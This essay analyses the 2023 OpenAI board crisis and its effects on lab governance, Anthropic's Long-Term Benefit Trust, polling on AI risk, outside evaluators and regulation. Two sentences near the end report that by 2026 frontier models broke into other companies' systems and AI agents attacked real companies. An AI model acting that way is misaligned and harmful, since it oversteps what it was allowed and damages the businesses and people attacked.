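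Many technology executives agreed. Robison (2023), in *Box CEO Aaron Levie’s top takeaway from OpenAI meltdown*, quoted Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, as telling a conference that the main lesson was "don't have weird corporate structures". Levie had a practical point, because tens of thousands of products relied on OpenAI and their makers could not tell that weekend whether the service would continue. Salman Khan, whose education charity Khan Academy used OpenAI's models, said his team had sought reassurance from its most senior contacts at Microsoft. The directors owed a duty to humanity, but they seem to have given little thought to the people who already depended on the company.

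Not everyone blamed the structure. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, thought the directors had behaved badly in several ways and that Toner should have resigned before publishing her paper. But in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023), she argued that a nonprofit board has cause to act if it thinks the chief executive is not fulfilling the mission. She also suggested that some investors might want a company that goes slowly. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed the failure on rich investors who would not accept the board's decision.

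Altman had often reassured people by saying that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, told WIRED in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. He added that if the board really had been powerless, it was probably good that everyone now knew. In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethical AI team, said she was in a way glad the episode had happened, because it showed that tying a nonprofit to a business does not work and that governments have to act.

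This argument has some merit, because a check that does not work can be worse than none if it persuades governments that they need not step in. But it depends heavily on Ord's "if", which may not hold. A better-prepared board might have won, and the attempt may have destroyed a power that had been real, though limited, until the directors used it badly.

Toner and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a blueprint for other companies. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), they themselves concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI would have, so governments had to start building effective regulation at once. Taylor and Summers, from the new board, replied in The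 Economist that they did not accept the pair's claims about what had happened at OpenAI.

The article deserves weight because the directors who wrote it had believed in the model and now said publicly that it had failed. But they also had a reason to blame profit incentives, since the other explanation was their own handling of the firing. Incentives and bad tactics both mattered, and it's unclear from one case how much each contributed. Whichever mattered more, they were right at least that the public should not depend on a check that works only when part-time directors carry out a near-perfect dismissal against the wishes of staff and investors.

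### Concern about AI risk

Khosla also used the firing to attack the worry behind it. He said sentient AI was about as likely to kill everyone as an asteroid, and that the subject was "not worthy of a conversation" (Robison, 2023). Reid Hoffman, another early investor in OpenAI and a former director, called the firing a failure of governance but said people should still pay attention to the risks.

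Polls on AI risk from before the firing make it easier to check whether opinion changed. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 1,989 adults on the Monday of the crisis, the figure was 43%. That small drop came too early to reflect how the crisis ended. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

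The firing is unlikely to have caused that year's fall in worry about human extinction, although a fall is what one would expect if the firing had made the worry look silly. Only 18% of Americans told Rethink Priorities in 2025 that they had heard of Sam Altman, so few can have changed their minds about extinction because of his dismissal. People probably worried less because they had used chatbots for two years and come to no obvious harm.

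After that fall, the share of worried Americans rose again during 2025, according to YouGov. By February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. But most people don't see the issue as urgent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported on a mid-2026 poll of about 3,000 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

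Worry about AI safety probably lost ground among investors and politicians for a year or two. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, often dismissed its supporters as doomers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The OpenAI crisis gave opponents an example of what such people do with power, but they also had money at stake and would have fought the bill anyway. By September 2026 the heads of the leading labs, including Altman, were calling for a slowdown after their own models had broken into other companies' systems.

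### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is the other frontier lab that gave outsiders with no financial stake a say over its board, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had announced the Trust by September 2023, two months before the firing, so it was not a response to OpenAI's crisis.

Anthropic's design avoids some of OpenAI's problems. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow into a majority within four years. The trustees do not run the company or dismiss its chief executive themselves, and the other directors represent shareholders. A clash would therefore probably start inside an ordinary company board, where investors would hear of it early. A dismissal would also need the support of directors whom the trustees chose but do not control. This would be slower than what OpenAI's directors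 could do in 2023 and much harder to do in secret.

Anthropic's Trust has an obvious weakness, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. This gives investors a formal way to override the trustees, whereas OpenAI's directors lost to pressure that their governing documents didn't mention.

Its early appointments were also cautious. The first directors the trustees chose included Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. They are more like the experienced executives Microsoft wanted for OpenAI's board than like Toner or McCauley. The trustees may have concluded from OpenAI's crisis that directors need authority with staff and investors, but there is no public record of their reasons, and any young company might have wanted the same people.

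No one has yet tested Anthropic's Trust in a serious dispute. The company kept it through its share listing, so the firing did not persuade the founders or investors to drop the idea. However, the founders hold a narrow majority of shareholder votes, which gives them considerable protection.

### The move to outside checks

By 2026 the argument had moved from who should sit on a lab's board to who should watch the lab from outside. That October Anthropic gave six people from the outside evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI agreed to outside assessors the next month. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law.

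A few of the earlier steps have a documented link to the firing. Toner and McCauley based their call for regulation on their time on the board. Toner also called for "AI auditors" in a TED talk, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said in GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* that the episode made it "crystal clear" that companies alone should not govern powerful AI.

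The firing also came in the last weeks of negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had just proposed that the makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, told WIRED that the events at OpenAI showed why law was necessary. The final deal that December included binding duties for such models. But Parliament had wanted them for months, so the crisis strengthened Benifei's argument for a position he already held.

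The only connection between the later steps and the firing is that the steps came afterwards. No public evidence ties METR's place inside Anthropic to the firing, and METR, under an earlier name, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in early 2023. In the three weeks before the firing, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Britain announced a state institute to test models. The bills in Congress followed a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies, a much stronger reason to legislate than a three-year-old boardroom dispute.

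After the firing failed in November 2023, nobody could plausibly say that OpenAI's board made outside checks unnecessary. That probably helped a little, but outside checks would very likely have arrived by 2026 anyway, and perhaps not much later than they did.

### What a successful removal would have taught others

In November 2023 few companies had a board that could have followed OpenAI's example. Musk and Zuckerberg controlled their own AI companies. Google had ended talks with its lab DeepMind in 2021, refusing to give it the independence it had asked for. So the precedent would have mattered mainly to Anthropic and to founders who had not yet decided how to set up their companies.

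The firing would have brought a real gain if OpenAI had kept most of its staff and carried on under Murati or Shear. Anthropic's trustees would have begun their work knowing that a board can dismiss a famous founder without losing the company. Amodei and later chief executives of OpenAI would have had more reason to be candid with their directors.

If the firing had held, Amazon and Google might have seen how Microsoft fared and asked for limits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose powers were still growing, before putting billions more into the company. They would have had perhaps a one in three chance of winning something substantial, such as a veto over dismissals or a cap on the number of directors the trustees could elect. Such a concession would have cancelled much of the gain.

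Most of founders' fear of boards like OpenAI's came from the attempt to fire Altman, and a successful removal would have added only a little to it. The usual objection is that founders would never again have accepted such a board. They would certainly have been nervous, but Levie warned against weird structures after the firing had failed, and founders have not rushed to copy OpenAI since. When Murati raised money for Thinking Machines in 2025, she reportedly secured a board vote that outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Founders had sought that kind of control long before 2023, though, so the firing may not explain her choice.

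If the firing had held, fewer founders might have adopted mission-based boards, but the remaining boards might also have been more credible. Before the firing, a founder could adopt such a board to reassure regulators and recruits at little personal risk, because nobody had seen one dismiss anyone. After a successful removal, only founders who were willing to lose their jobs would have chosen one.

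The lesson would have been much worse in the more likely case, where the directors held firm and most of the staff followed Altman to Microsoft. Other boards would have concluded that they could lose the company even if a dismissal stuck. Investors would have seen that they could take over a business without voting shares, using a licence to its technology, control of its computers and job offers to its staff. Because Microsoft never had to carry out its plan, there is still some doubt about whether the staff would really have gone, which a completed move would have removed.

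If the directors had never fired Altman, Anthropic's investors would have had less reason to worry about its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and founders would have had less reason to avoid boards like OpenAI's. But Altman could have kept telling governments that his board could dismiss him, and many officials would have believed it.

A smooth removal would have had a similar drawback. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation could have pointed to OpenAI as proof that a lab can govern itself, just as France, Germany and Italy were asking for self-regulation in Europe. The European Parliament would probably still have got its binding rules. In the United States, where no such law was close to passing, the board's removal of such a powerful executive would have given lawmakers a very good excuse to wait.
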